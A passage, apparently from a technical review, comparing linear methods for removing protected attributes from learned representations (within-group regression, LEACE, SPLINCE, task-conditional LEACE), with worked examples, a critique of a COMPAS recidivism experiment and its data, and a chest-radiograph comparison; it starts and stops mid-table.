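| Perfect comparable groups | (0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, 0) |
| Imperfect groups (within-group slope 0.1) | (0.5, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.075, −0.0375) |

Whole-sample regression creates a conditional covariance of −0.1875 in the second coordinate, which had none. In the first coordinate, it changes the conditional covariance from 0.3 to −0.375, which is larger in magnitude. Someone concerned with the covariance among people with the same z would have done better to leave both coordinates unchanged.

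The *law of total covariance* explains how whole-sample regression still reaches zero overall. For any output s,

Cov(s, x) = E[Cov(s, x | z)] + Cov(E[s | z], E[x | z]).

The first term on the right is the average covariance among people with the same z. The second term arises because people with different z tend to have different x. For the first coordinate after whole-sample regression, the terms are −0.375 and +0.375. People with a high x tend to have a high z, which raises their coordinate. The correction offsets this by giving them lower values than other people with the same z.

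### Proposition 3.2 and its limit

In practice, C is an estimate. The earlier formula for the within-group estimate can be written as

Â = A + BΓ_w + N,

where Γ_w is the within-group slope of z on x and N is the error due to noise in the training data. Subtracting Âx leaves

y − Âx = −BΓ_w x − Nx + Bz + e.

If we treat the training sample as random too, N averages zero whatever the values of x and z, so Nx has no covariance with x. Therefore

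Cov(y − Âx, x | z) = −B Cov(Γ_w x, x | z).

This is Proposition 3.2 of Bower and colleagues, except that the printed version omits a transpose. Γ_w stays inside the covariance because the person whose vector we correct may be in the training sample, in which case their x affects Γ_w. For someone outside the training sample, the right-hand side is −B E[Γ_w] Var(x | z). An average within-group slope of 0.1 gives (−0.075, −0.0375), the last row of the table.

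Bower and colleagues conclude that the corrected representation is conditionally uncorrelated with x if Â = A or if the members of each group share the same z. In the case of shared z, however, the zero is an average over all the training samples that someone might have drawn. A hospital has only one sample and one Â. For its next patient, the conditional covariance is

(A − Â) Var(x | z),

which is zero only if the estimate happens to be exactly right. The errors would average out over many hospitals that each drew their own sample, but not over the patients of one hospital.

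Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people in perfectly matched groups of ten, and the noise variance is 1. Each entry of Â then has a standard error of about √(1.48/1,000) = 0.038, by the variance formula given earlier. The remaining conditional covariance is typically about 0.03 per coordinate, even in a coordinate that x did not originally affect.

This error is small for one coordinate, but the errors add up. In a vector of 768 coordinates with independent noise, the squared length of A − Â averages 768 × 0.00148, or about 1.14. Two people with the same z whose values of x differ by one unit therefore have expected vectors about 1.07 noise standard deviations apart.

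Ritov and colleagues define an approximate version of conditional parity, which allows the distributions for different values of x to differ by up to a small distance. One such distance is the largest gap that any rule could produce between the rates at which it flags the two kinds of people. For normal noise, the gap is about 1.5 percentage points for a rule that uses one coordinate, but about 41 points for the best rule that uses all 768. Using that best rule requires estimating the direction of A − Â, which anyone with enough new data on x and z could do. He and colleagues find similar behaviour in linear erasure. When the original signal is strong, the squared difference that remains on new data grows with the number of coordinates divided by the number of people, not with the strength of the signal.

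### When zero covariance means independence

If the factor model is exact and C = A, the corrected representation is Bz + e. The noise e is independent of x and z together, so among people with the same z, Bz + e has the same distribution for every x. This is full conditional parity, and it does not require normal distributions. The weaker, covariance-based aim therefore matters only when the model or the estimate is wrong.

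Whole-sample regression needs an extra assumption to reach demographic parity. The corrected vector is Bw + e, and the regression guarantees only that w is uncorrelated with x. If x and z are jointly normal, w is also independent of x. But if severity varies more among men than among women, w and the corrected vector also vary more among men.

For a categorical attribute, *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent: the representation has zero covariance with the attribute, every category has the same average vector, and no linear predictor of the category does better than a constant guess under any convex measure of error, such as the one used in logistic regression. The proof uses *Jensen's inequality*, which implies that a linear predictor's expected error is at least what it would be if everyone's vector were replaced by their category's average. If those averages are all equal,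 the replacement gives everyone the same vector, so the predictor's expected error is at least that of a constant guess.

Another equivalent condition is that every linear predictor has the same average output in each category. *LEACE* calls this "statistical parity", but it is weaker than demographic parity.

The model can fail in several ways that leave some dependence on x after the correction.

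In the earlier example, every woman at one level of severity had the value 3, while half the men had 1 and half had 5. The two groups had the same mean, so the conditional covariance was zero, but their variances differed, and a rule that flagged values above 4 flagged only men.

**Interactions.** Suppose a coordinate equals 2z + xz, where severity z is 0, 1 or 2, so the direct effect of being male equals z. With one man and one woman at each severity, within-group regression gives the average effect, 1. Subtracting it leaves the man one point below the woman at severity 0, level with her at severity 1 and one point above her at severity 2. The covariances conditional on severity are −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average zero, but no single C makes all three zero.

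Linear debiasing can fail when the attributes affect the representation nonlinearly. Suppose a coordinate equals 2^(x + z), where x is severity and z is 0 for women and 1 for men. At severities 0, 1 and 2, the coordinate is 1, 2 and 4 for women and 2, 4 and 8 for men. The gap grows from 1 to 4, so subtracting the same number from every man's coordinate can't close it at every severity. Taking logarithms first solves the problem because it makes the gap the same at every severity.

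### Nonlinear steps after the correction

A nonlinear step in a later model can also bring back a difference in averages. Many classifiers compute a weighted sum and convert it into a probability with the S-shaped *sigmoid* function. Suppose every woman has a sum of −2, while half the men have −4 and half have 0. Both sexes average −2, so the sum has no covariance with sex. But the average probability is 12 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men.

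In *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024) found this effect in vectors from the MIMIC chest X-rays. They measured how strongly predictions of fluid around the lungs depended on protected attributes, and included in the check the sigmoid that converts scores to probabilities. Whole-sample correction shrank the coefficient for age from 2.237 to 0.453 and that for being Black from −0.483 to −0.117, but both remained statistically significant. Every coefficient was exactly zero in the earlier study by Weber and colleagues, which used scores before this conversion.

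Rügamer and colleagues propose a correction that accounts for the nonlinear function, and it reduced these coefficients to −0.011 and −0.001. In a logistic model with a constant term, the coefficients are zero exactly when the predicted probabilities have zero overall covariance with x. The new correction therefore still controls an average, but now of the predictions themselves. A different nonlinear function would need its own correction.

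Picking the highest-scoring of several classes is another nonlinear step, even when each class's score is linear in the coordinates. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a representation with two coordinates and four clusters of people, one in each quadrant. Suppose the clusters are equally large, with men in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and women in the other two. Each coordinate then has zero covariance with sex, but a standard four-class linear classifier can learn to predict a person's quadrant, which reveals their sex.

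Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class classifier cannot reveal a two-valued attribute. These assumptions are stronger than zero covariance. They rule out any useful prediction of x from a weighted sum and a threshold, but such prediction is possible in the example of unequal variances.

One response is to add nonlinear features, such as squares and products of the coordinates, and remove their covariance with x too. Kernel methods do this with a very large set of features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that this protects only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. It would give full independence only if the features were approximately normal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) similarly finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer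 limited guarantees of complete erasure.

Nonlinearity can also mislead someone who has measured z and wants to check a correction. A common check is to regress both the output and x on z and correlate the residuals, which gives the *partial correlation*. *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation* (2019) explains that if all the variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. Otherwise, the partial correlation can be zero when the output and x are dependent given z, or nonzero when they are independent given z. In the interaction example, it is zero although x affects the corrected coordinate at two of the three severities.

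Conversely, *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas* (2026) shows that the partial correlation can be close to 1 when the variables are conditionally independent. For example, let z have a standard normal distribution, and let x and the output each equal z² plus a little independent noise. A linear regression on z explains none of the variation in z², so the residuals of x and the output are strongly correlated. But among people with the same z, x and the output vary only because of their separate noise terms, so they are independent.

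### The conflict when the outcome is binary

The conflict between the two covariances does not depend on the factor model. He and colleagues proved a version for a two-valued protected attribute x and a two-valued outcome t, such as whether a patient has a disease. Here t takes the place of z. Let g be the difference in disease rates,

g = P(t = 1 | x = 1) − P(t = 1 | x = 0).

This is also the slope from regressing t on x, so g corresponds to Γ.

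Their theorem has a linear part and a general part. For the linear part, take any corrected representation that has zero overall covariance with x, and let s be a weighted sum of its coordinates. Suppose the average of s depends only on whether a person has the disease, and is m₁ for the sick and m₀ for the healthy, whatever their sex. The average of s within a sex is then

m₀ + P(t = 1 | x)(m₁ − m₀),

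and the averages for the two sexes differ by g(m₁ − m₀). Zero overall covariance requires this difference to be zero. If g is not zero, then m₁ = m₀, and s no longer distinguishes the sick from the healthy on average.

The general part replaces covariance with independence. If the whole representation is independent of x, as it is after perfect nonlinear erasure, and g is not zero, then any output that satisfies equalized odds must be independent of t, and so useless for predicting it. The proof repeats the argument above for the average of every bounded function of s. Fair classification researchers already knew of this conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, and the linear part extends it to methods that control only averages.

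Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of men and women, and 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women have a disease, so g is 0.4. A score averages 1 for sick patients of either sex and 0 for healthy ones, so men average 0.6 and women 0.2. Subtracting 0.4 from every man's score makes the averages equal, but puts men 0.4 below women with the same disease status, on average. Giving every sick woman a score of 3 and leaving the other scores unchanged also makes the averages equal, at 0.6, but sick women then score three times as high as sick men on average.

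The law of total covariance accounts for the trade-off exactly. Let q be the share of patients with the disease. For outcome t, let c_t be the covariance between the representation y and x among patients with that outcome, μ_t their average vector and ρ_t the share of them who are men. Then

Cov(y, x) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

The last term is the part of the covariance that arises because both the average score and the proportion of men differ between the sick and the healthy. In the example, q is 0.4, and men make up three quarters of the sick and one third of the healthy. Before the correction, c₀ and c₁ are zero, and the last term is 0.1. Subtracting 0.4 from every man's score reduces the last term to 0.083 and makes the first two terms add up to −0.083.

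If c₀ and c₁ are both zero, the formula reduces to

Cov(y, x) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(y, t).

This is the overall covariance that must remain if the correction removes all covariance among patients with the same outcome. It corresponds to BΓ Var(x) in the factor model.

He and colleagues also show which comparisons get worse when a correction removes the overall covariance. Suppose the scores are normal with the same variance in every group, and the gap between sick and healthy patients of the same sex is two standard deviations. Before the correction, the score ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one 92 per cent of the time. The correction lowers the men's scores, which doesn't change this figure for pairs of the same sex. But the figure falls to 80 per cent when the sick patient is a man and the healthy one a woman, and rises to 98 per cent when the sick patient is a woman and the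 healthy one a man. With the disease rates above, half of all sick–healthy pairs consist of a sick man and a healthy woman, and only one in twelve consists of a sick woman and a healthy man, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.87.

If g is zero, the two conditions no longer conflict, but satisfying one doesn't guarantee the other. In an example from He and colleagues, x and t are independent fair coin tosses, and the representation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The representation is independent of x, but anyone who also knows t can work out x exactly.

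The general part of the theorem also depends on t having only two values. Suppose patients are mildly, moderately or severely ill. Half of the women and a fifth of the men are moderately ill, and the rest of each sex is split equally between mild and severe. Mild cases score 0, severe cases score 1, and moderate cases score 0 or 1 by coin toss. Half of each sex then scores 1, and the score does not depend on sex among equally ill patients, yet it still carries information about severity. Average severity is the same for both sexes if the three grades are numbered 0, 1 and 2, so Γ is zero even though sex and severity are not independent.

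### Equalized odds and the hidden attribute

Demographic parity implies zero overall covariance, and equalized odds implies zero covariance among people with the same true outcome t. Bower and colleagues condition on the hidden z instead of t, so their aim differs from equalized odds. Even a perfect estimate of A doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

Suppose severity is normally distributed within each sex, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for women and 1 for men, and doctors diagnose a disease whenever severity exceeds 1. Suppose also that a corrected coordinate equals severity exactly, so it satisfies conditional parity given z. A rule that flags values above 1.5 treats equally ill men and women the same, but it flags 62 per cent of the men with the disease and only 42 per cent of the women with it, because the diagnosed men are more severely ill on average.

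## The recidivism risk experiment

Bower and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on a single dataset, records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica, an American news organisation, compiled the records in 2016 to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed and reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of the white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0 per cent of the Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of the white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar proportions of each race reoffended among the people labelled high-risk. Both sides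 were right about the numbers. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't equalize both the error rates and the proportion of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.

### Data and procedure

In the experiment, y contains a defendant's age, counts of juvenile and adult felonies and misdemeanours, and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. The protected attribute is race, and Bower and colleagues kept only African-American and white defendants.

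Nobody observes z, the true propensity to commit crime, so the comparable groups are based on later behaviour. One group contains everyone who did not reoffend within two years. Each of the other groups contains reoffenders whose new charges were of the same degree.

Bower and colleagues divided the data into three parts. They used the first to estimate A, the second to train a logistic regression that predicts reoffending, and the third to test it. They trained one model on the raw features and another on the debiased ones, and averaged the results over 30 splits into training and test sets. Neither model used race as an input, although the correction uses it.

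A model "flags" a defendant whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Bower and colleagues used the 50th and 80th percentiles, which they took from Northpointe's definitions of medium and high risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) gives slightly different definitions, in which medium risk starts at a score of 5 and high risk at 8. But 46 per cent of the defendants in ProPublica's file score at least 5 and 19 per cent score at least 8, so the percentile thresholds flag roughly as many people as COMPAS does.

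### Error rates by race

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders the model flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders it does not flag. The table corrects two apparent misprints, explained below.

| Threshold | Group | False positives, raw | False positives, debiased | False negatives, raw | False negatives, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | White | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
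| 50th percentile | African-American | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 80th percentile | White | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 80th percentile | African-American | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

At the 50th percentile, the raw model's racial gaps were in the same direction as those of COMPAS, even though the model used only a few features and did not use race. Its false-positive gap was slightly smaller (18 percentage points, compared with 21 for COMPAS), and its false-negative gap was larger (27, compared with 20).

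At the 80th percentile, debiasing reduced the false-positive gap from 6 percentage points to zero and the false-negative gap from 19 points to 4. At the 50th percentile, the false-negative gap fell from 27 points to 4, but the false-positive gap reversed, from 18 points against African-Americans to 15 points against white defendants. Bower and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and describe the smaller gap as an improvement.

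Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, fell from 0.67 to 0.65 at the 50th percentile and from 0.61 to 0.60 at the 80th. COMPAS had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.61, respectively. None of these figures is high, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would be correct for 53 per cent of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file.

### Apparent misprints

For the 80th percentile, the paper prints the debiased false-positive rate as 0.9 for both races and for the whole population. A model that flags only a fifth of defendants can't flag 90 per cent of the non-reoffenders, who are about half of all defendants, so these values must be 0.09. The raw population rate, printed as 0.8, must also be 0.08.

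Another error is harder to spot. At the 50th percentile, the paper gives a debiased false-positive rate of 0.40 for the population, but 0.42 for white defendants and 0.27 for African-Americans. The population rate should be an average of the two, weighted by the number of non-reoffenders in each group. Barenstein counts 1,488 white and 1,795 Black non-reoffenders in ProPublica's file, which gives

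(1,488 × 0.42 + 1,795 × 0.27)/3,283 = 0.34.

The same calculation, with reoffenders as the weights for false negatives, reproduces all seven of the other population rates to two decimal places.

If 0.40 were correct and the African-American rate were the misprint, that rate would have to be about 0.38, and the reversed gap would be only 4 points. This is unlikely, because a population rate of 0.40 implies an accuracy of 0.63, while 0.34 implies 0.66, which is closer to the reported 0.65. Bower and colleagues also call the false-negative rates, which are 4 points apart, "nearly equalized", but say only that the false-positive gap has improved.

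There is also a small discrepancy at the 80th percentile, where the accuracies are about 3 points lower than the printed error rates imply for groups of these sizes.

### What the correction achieved

Because the outcome groups depend on whether people reoffended, the correction is meant to achieve something close to equalized odds. After the correction, the racial difference in the logistic regression's weighted sum of features averages zero across the outcome groups in the data used to estimate A. This condition is weaker than equalized odds. Comparing error rates by race is a reasonable test, but smaller gaps do not show that people in the same outcome group had the same propensity to commit crime.

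At the 50th percentile, the correction went past demographic parity and reversed which group was flagged at a higher rate. Combining the error rates with Barenstein's counts shows that the raw model flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants. The debiased model flagged 47 and 53 per cent, although 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended according to the data. At the 80th percentile, the debiased model still flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, 21 per cent against 16.

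Skewed features could explain this pattern. Suppose everyone in one group has one earlier offence, while in another group eight people in ten have one and two have eleven. The averages are 1 and 3, so the correction subtracts 2 from everyone in the second group, leaving eight in ten at −1 and two at 9. Both groups now average 1, but which group is flagged more often depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0 flags everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second, while a threshold of 5 flags only that fifth.

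The experiment's most important omission is a comparison with whole-sample regression. If we ignore the division by degree of charge, the omitted-variable formula says that the two corrections differ for each feature by the gap between reoffenders and non-reoffenders of the same race, times the racial difference in reoffending rates, which is 0.12 here. If reoffenders had on average two more earlier offences than non-reoffenders of the same race, the corrections would differ by only about a quarter of an offence. Whole-sample regression might therefore have produced similar error rates, and the experiment gives no evidence that using comparable groups improved the result.

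Bower and colleagues also didn't test the groups, for example by forming them differently or comparing the slopes from different groups. They didn't try to predict race from the debiased features either. Subtracting a fraction from whole-number counts, as in the earlier example, can make race easier for a nonlinear model to detect, although a logistic regression can't exploit this.

The experiment is also statistically easy. With about six features and thousands of defendants, errors in the estimate of A are unlikely to add up as they can in a vector of 768 numbers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on the output of a neural network.

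### Errors in ProPublica's file

Bower and colleagues used ProPublica's two-year file, in which Barenstein later found a serious error. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the start of April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if COMPAS had scored them by April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored later who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. This raised the file's reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

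The error affects this experiment less than its size suggests. False-positive rates do not change, because they depend only on non-reoffenders, whom the error does not affect. COMPAS's false-negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had COMPAS scores similar to the others'. Accuracy is more sensitive to the error because it depends on the proportion of reoffenders. The extra people also give reoffenders too much weight in the estimate of A, which matters if the effect of race on a feature differs between reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

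The age feature is also wrong, because ProPublica calculated people's ages as of April 2016 instead of when they received their scores in 2013 or 2014. The error is smaller for the 998 extra reoffenders, whose scores were more recent, so it is correlated with the outcome the model predicts. ProPublica also matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400 cases.

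In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to the common practice of testing new fairness methods on these data. They point out that the two-year period includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, when a pretrial risk score no longer applies. Rearrest can also be observed only for people who are free, so earlier detention decisions affect who appears in the data. Bao, Zhou and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a generic benchmark and recommend well-designed simulations instead. A simulation would suit Algorithm 1 particularly well, because the researcher would know the true A and z and could check the estimate and the groups.

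*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but notes their limits as a flexible benchmark. Researchers still use the data, as Parikh and colleagues did in their 2026 study of invariance.

### Arrest as a measure of reoffending

The file records new arrests rather than new crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, because social biases affect whom the police arrest. Bao and colleagues warn that the error in using arrests to measure crime is correlated with race.

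This error makes the groups less comparable. Suppose that half of the defendants of each race reoffend, and that police rearrest 80 per cent of the Black reoffenders but only 40 per cent of the white ones. Out of 100 defendants of each race, 60 Black and 80 white defendants have no new arrest, including 10 Black and 30 white reoffenders. Among the defendants who supposedly did not reoffend, the white defendants therefore have a higher average propensity to commit crime than the Black defendants.

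As with the unevenly diagnosed patients described earlier, the regression then underestimates the direct effect of race on any feature that rises with propensity, such as the number of earlier offences. If police also arrested Black people more readily in the past, the correction should remove that direct effect but will leave some of it.

The same mistake distorts the evaluation. If the model flags one of the 30 white reoffenders whom the police did not catch, the evaluation counts that correct prediction as a false positive.

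The direction of the error in the comparable groups may depend on which crimes and places the data cover. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) note ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. But in their own data on about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states, police generally arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders for robbery and assault, and both groups at similar rates for murder and rape. Lower arrest rates in areas with a larger share of Black offenders largely explained the difference.

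### Making the features independent of race

Lum and Johndrow chose a different aim because they were concerned about arrest data. In *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016), they make the features fully independent of race, so that any model using only those features satisfies demographic parity. Johndrow and Lum (2017) develop the method further in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, a preprint of a paper published in *The Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2019.

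The method adjusts one feature at a time. It estimates a person's percentile on the feature among people of the same race, then replaces the person's value with the value at that percentile in the whole population. For instance, a Black defendant at the 70th percentile of prior offences among Black defendants gets the count at the 70th percentile among all defendants. From the second feature on, the percentile estimate also accounts for the features already adjusted, because features that are each independent of race can still predict race together.

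Many people have the same number of offences, so the method assigns them random percentiles within the range they share. Johndrow and Lum average the predictions over 50 adjusted datasets to limit the effect of this randomness. They describe the criminal-record counts as highly dispersed. Matching whole distributions handles such features better than shifting an average, but it requires a good model of each distribution.

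The experiment applied the method to ProPublica's data, using a random forest to predict rearrest from age, sex and four variables counting earlier offences. Adjusting the features raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.72 in the 2016 paper and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.71 in the 2017 preprint. Northpointe reported an AUROC of 0.70 for COMPAS.

The preprint also gives false-positive rates at a predicted-risk threshold of 0.5. Adjustment reduced the rate for Black defendants from 0.24 to 0.18, but raised it from 0.13 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.12 to 0.19 for Hispanic defendants. Combined with the reoffending rates in ProPublica's file, the published figures imply that the original model flagged about 40 per cent of Black defendants and 24 per cent of white defendants, while the adjusted model flagged about 35 and 36 per cent respectively.

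Johndrow and Lum defend this aim on the grounds that nobody can measure how far arrests misrepresent reoffending. They argue that, without adequate evidence of a real difference, the reasonable starting assumption is that all races reoffend at the same rate. In the factor model, this assumption corresponds to Γ = 0, so comparable groups would be unnecessary.

Johndrow and Lum's adjusted model produces more false positives among white defendants partly because it flags both groups equally often even though their recorded reoffending rates differ. Algorithm 1 is supposed to avoid this problem when its groups are based on the outcome. Yet at the 50th percentile, its false-positive rate was 15 points higher for white defendants, compared with 4 points higher in Johndrow and Lum's test, although the two tests used different models, features and thresholds.

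## Corrections that do not need the attribute of each new person

Algorithm 1 and Johndrow and Lum's method both use a defendant's race to correct that defendant's features, but a court may not know the defendant's race, or the law may bar its use. The alternative is to fit a transformation once, on data that include x, and then apply the same transformation to everyone.

### Projecting out the protected directions

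With one protected attribute, A is a single column of numbers, and the term Ax moves people's vectors back and forth along one direction. A *projection* removes all variation along that direction. The simplest version, with y measured from its mean, is

y′ = (I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ)y.

Multiplying A by the matrix in brackets gives zero, so Ax disappears whatever the person's value of x. The projection depends on the direction of A, not its length. If an estimate of A is twice as large as it should be, subtraction overcorrects, but projection still removes Ax completely.

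In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this idea to word embeddings, where nobody records x. They took pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted each pair's mean from both of its vectors, and treated the main direction of the remaining variation as the gender direction. They then removed this direction from words that should be neutral, such as the names of most occupations. Each pair is a small comparable group, and FACE later used the same procedure with larger groups.

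Projection also removes any permissible signal that lies along A. In the two-coordinate example, A = (0.4, 0), so projection sets the first coordinate to zero for everyone. Subtracting Ax instead leaves z + e₁ and 0.5z + e₂. If both noise terms have variance 1, the best linear prediction of z explains 56 per cent of its variance after subtraction and 20 per cent after projection. In the four-patient example, the representation has one coordinate, so projection would set it to zero for every patient.

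The projection removes a share of B's squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between A and B, here 0.8. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the projection may remove very little from a vector with that many dimensions. But sex and severity might well affect the same features of a scan, in which case it would remove more.

Removing many directions makes the problem worse. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to recover the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. *LEACE* reports a test of removing word classes, such as noun and verb, from a language model's vectors. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

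### LEACE

LEACE stands for "least-squares concept erasure". Let μ be the mean of y, Σ_yy its covariance matrix and Σ_yx its covariance with x. Let W be the *whitening* matrix (Σ_yy^½)⁺, which turns the coordinates into uncorrelated ones with variance 1. The corrected vector is

y′ = y − W⁺QW(y − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_yx. LEACE thus whitens the vector, finds the part responsible for the covariance with x, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it.

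The same result comes from two ordinary regressions. Predict x from y by least squares, call the prediction x̂, then regress y on x̂ and subtract the fitted part. LEACE is therefore whole-sample regression with a prediction in place of the true x. With one protected attribute,

y′ = y − (A + BΓ)(x̂ − E[x])/R²,

where R² is the share of the variance in x that the prediction explains. The division by R² is necessary because x̂ varies less than x, so subtracting (A + BΓ)x̂ alone would remove only a share R² of the covariance.

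Of all linear maps with a constant term that remove the overall covariance, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the vector. That change is still 1/R² times the change made by the oracle version, which uses each person's true x. In the two-coordinate example with noise variance 1, R² is 0.32, so the change is about three times as large. If a linear model can predict x almost perfectly, the two corrections are nearly identical.

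LEACE is usually an *oblique* projection, so it does not move each point to the nearest position in the remaining space. An oblique projection can change the data less on average than an orthogonal one. Suppose we want to remove the direction (1, 0) from the two-coordinate example. The orthogonal projection sets y₁ to zero, while an oblique projection can set it to 0.48y₂, the best linear guess of y₁ from y₂. Both remove the direction, but the oblique projection reduces the average squared change from 2.56 to 2.27.

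The paper tested LEACE on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT to predict 28 professions. Removing gender from the vectors reduced accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent and the typical gap between the sexes in true-positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the corrected vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but also raised the gap to 0.158. The gap compares men and women in the same profession, while LEACE controls only the covariance over everyone.

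LEACE removes the direction A + BΓ rather than A, because Σ_yx equals (A + BΓ)Var(x). In the two-coordinate example, the covariance among people with the same z is about (0.01, −0.08) after LEACE, compared with (−0.375, −0.1875) after whole-sample regression. LEACE achieves this reduction largely by removing the permissible signal. A one-unit rise in z went with an average change of (1.2, 0.5) in the vector before the correction, and (−0.02, 0.16) after it.

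### Preserving the covariance with a task

If the hospital knows which task the vectors are for, it can try to protect the signal for that task. Let t be the task label, such as a diagnosis. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the matrix P that changes the vectors least while satisfying

PΣ_yx = 0 and PΣ_yt = Σ_yt.

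The first condition is the same as for LEACE, and the second keeps the covariance with the task label exactly as it was. Their method, SPLINCE, has the solution

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to WΣ_yx. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for a space of the same dimension that contains WΣ_yt. With one attribute and one task, a solution exists unless Σ_yx and Σ_yt point in the same or opposite directions.

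The second condition often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model trained from scratch on either output makes the same predictions, provided the training uses no regularization (a penalty on large weights) and has a unique solution. This holds because an invertible linear map converts one output into the other. In the example above, the vectors (0, y₂) and (0.48y₂, y₂) contain the same information.

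SPLINCE can therefore help only when the later model is regularized, nonlinear or already fixed. Regularized classifiers of biographies and toxic comments were more accurate with SPLINCE than with LEACE when the task and the attribute were strongly correlated.

Holstege and colleagues also applied the methods to the last layer of three Llama language models without retraining them. They wanted to remove stereotypes about occupations while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. This figure fell to 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For factual gender, the figure was originally 15.7, and it became 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual-gender figure fell from 19.0 to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE.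 SPLINCE retained more factual gender than LEACE in all three models, but it still changed the factual-gender figures considerably, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve a model's behaviour.

### Removing covariance within each task label

SPLINCE still sets the overall covariance with x to zero. If the task label and the attribute are binary and correlated, the incompatibility theorem given earlier means that some covariance must remain among people with the same label. He and colleagues therefore change the target. Their *task-conditional LEACE* uses the covariances c₀ and c₁ between y and x among people with t = 0 and t = 1:

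y′ = y − W⁺Q_cW(y − μ),

where Q_c projects onto the space spanned by Wc₀ and Wc₁. On the data used for fitting, this makes the covariance with x zero within each label. It removes up to two directions, while LEACE removes one.

If the diagnosis captured everything in z, both c₀ and c₁ would be multiples of A, and the method would remove only the direction of A. Task-conditional LEACE is thus the projection counterpart of within-group regression with outcome groups, such as the groups of defendants in the recidivism experiment. It has the same weakness as that regression, because it also removes some of the severity signal if severity is correlated with sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

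| Method | Labels for fitting | Labels for each new person | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sample regression | x | x | Zero overall covariance |
| Within-group regression | x and comparable groups | x | Zero covariance within groups |
| Projection along A | Comparable groups, plus x unless it causes most of the variation within them | None | No variation along A |
| LEACE | x | None | Zero overall covariance |
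| SPLINCE | x and t | None | Zero overall covariance, with the covariance with t unchanged |
| Task-conditional LEACE | x and t for the same people | None | Zero covariance within each task label |

### Chest tubes in radiographs

He and colleagues compared these methods on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which drains the air and so reveals that the patient has already been treated. Pneumothorax appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without one. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

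The vectors had 768 coordinates and came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. He and colleagues fitted each correction on one set of patients, trained "attackers" (models that predict the attribute from the corrected vectors) on a second set, and ran all tests on a third. For the conditional figures, the attacker also received the diagnosis as an input, and the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis. Except in the last row, the attacker is a logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

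| AUROC | Raw vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
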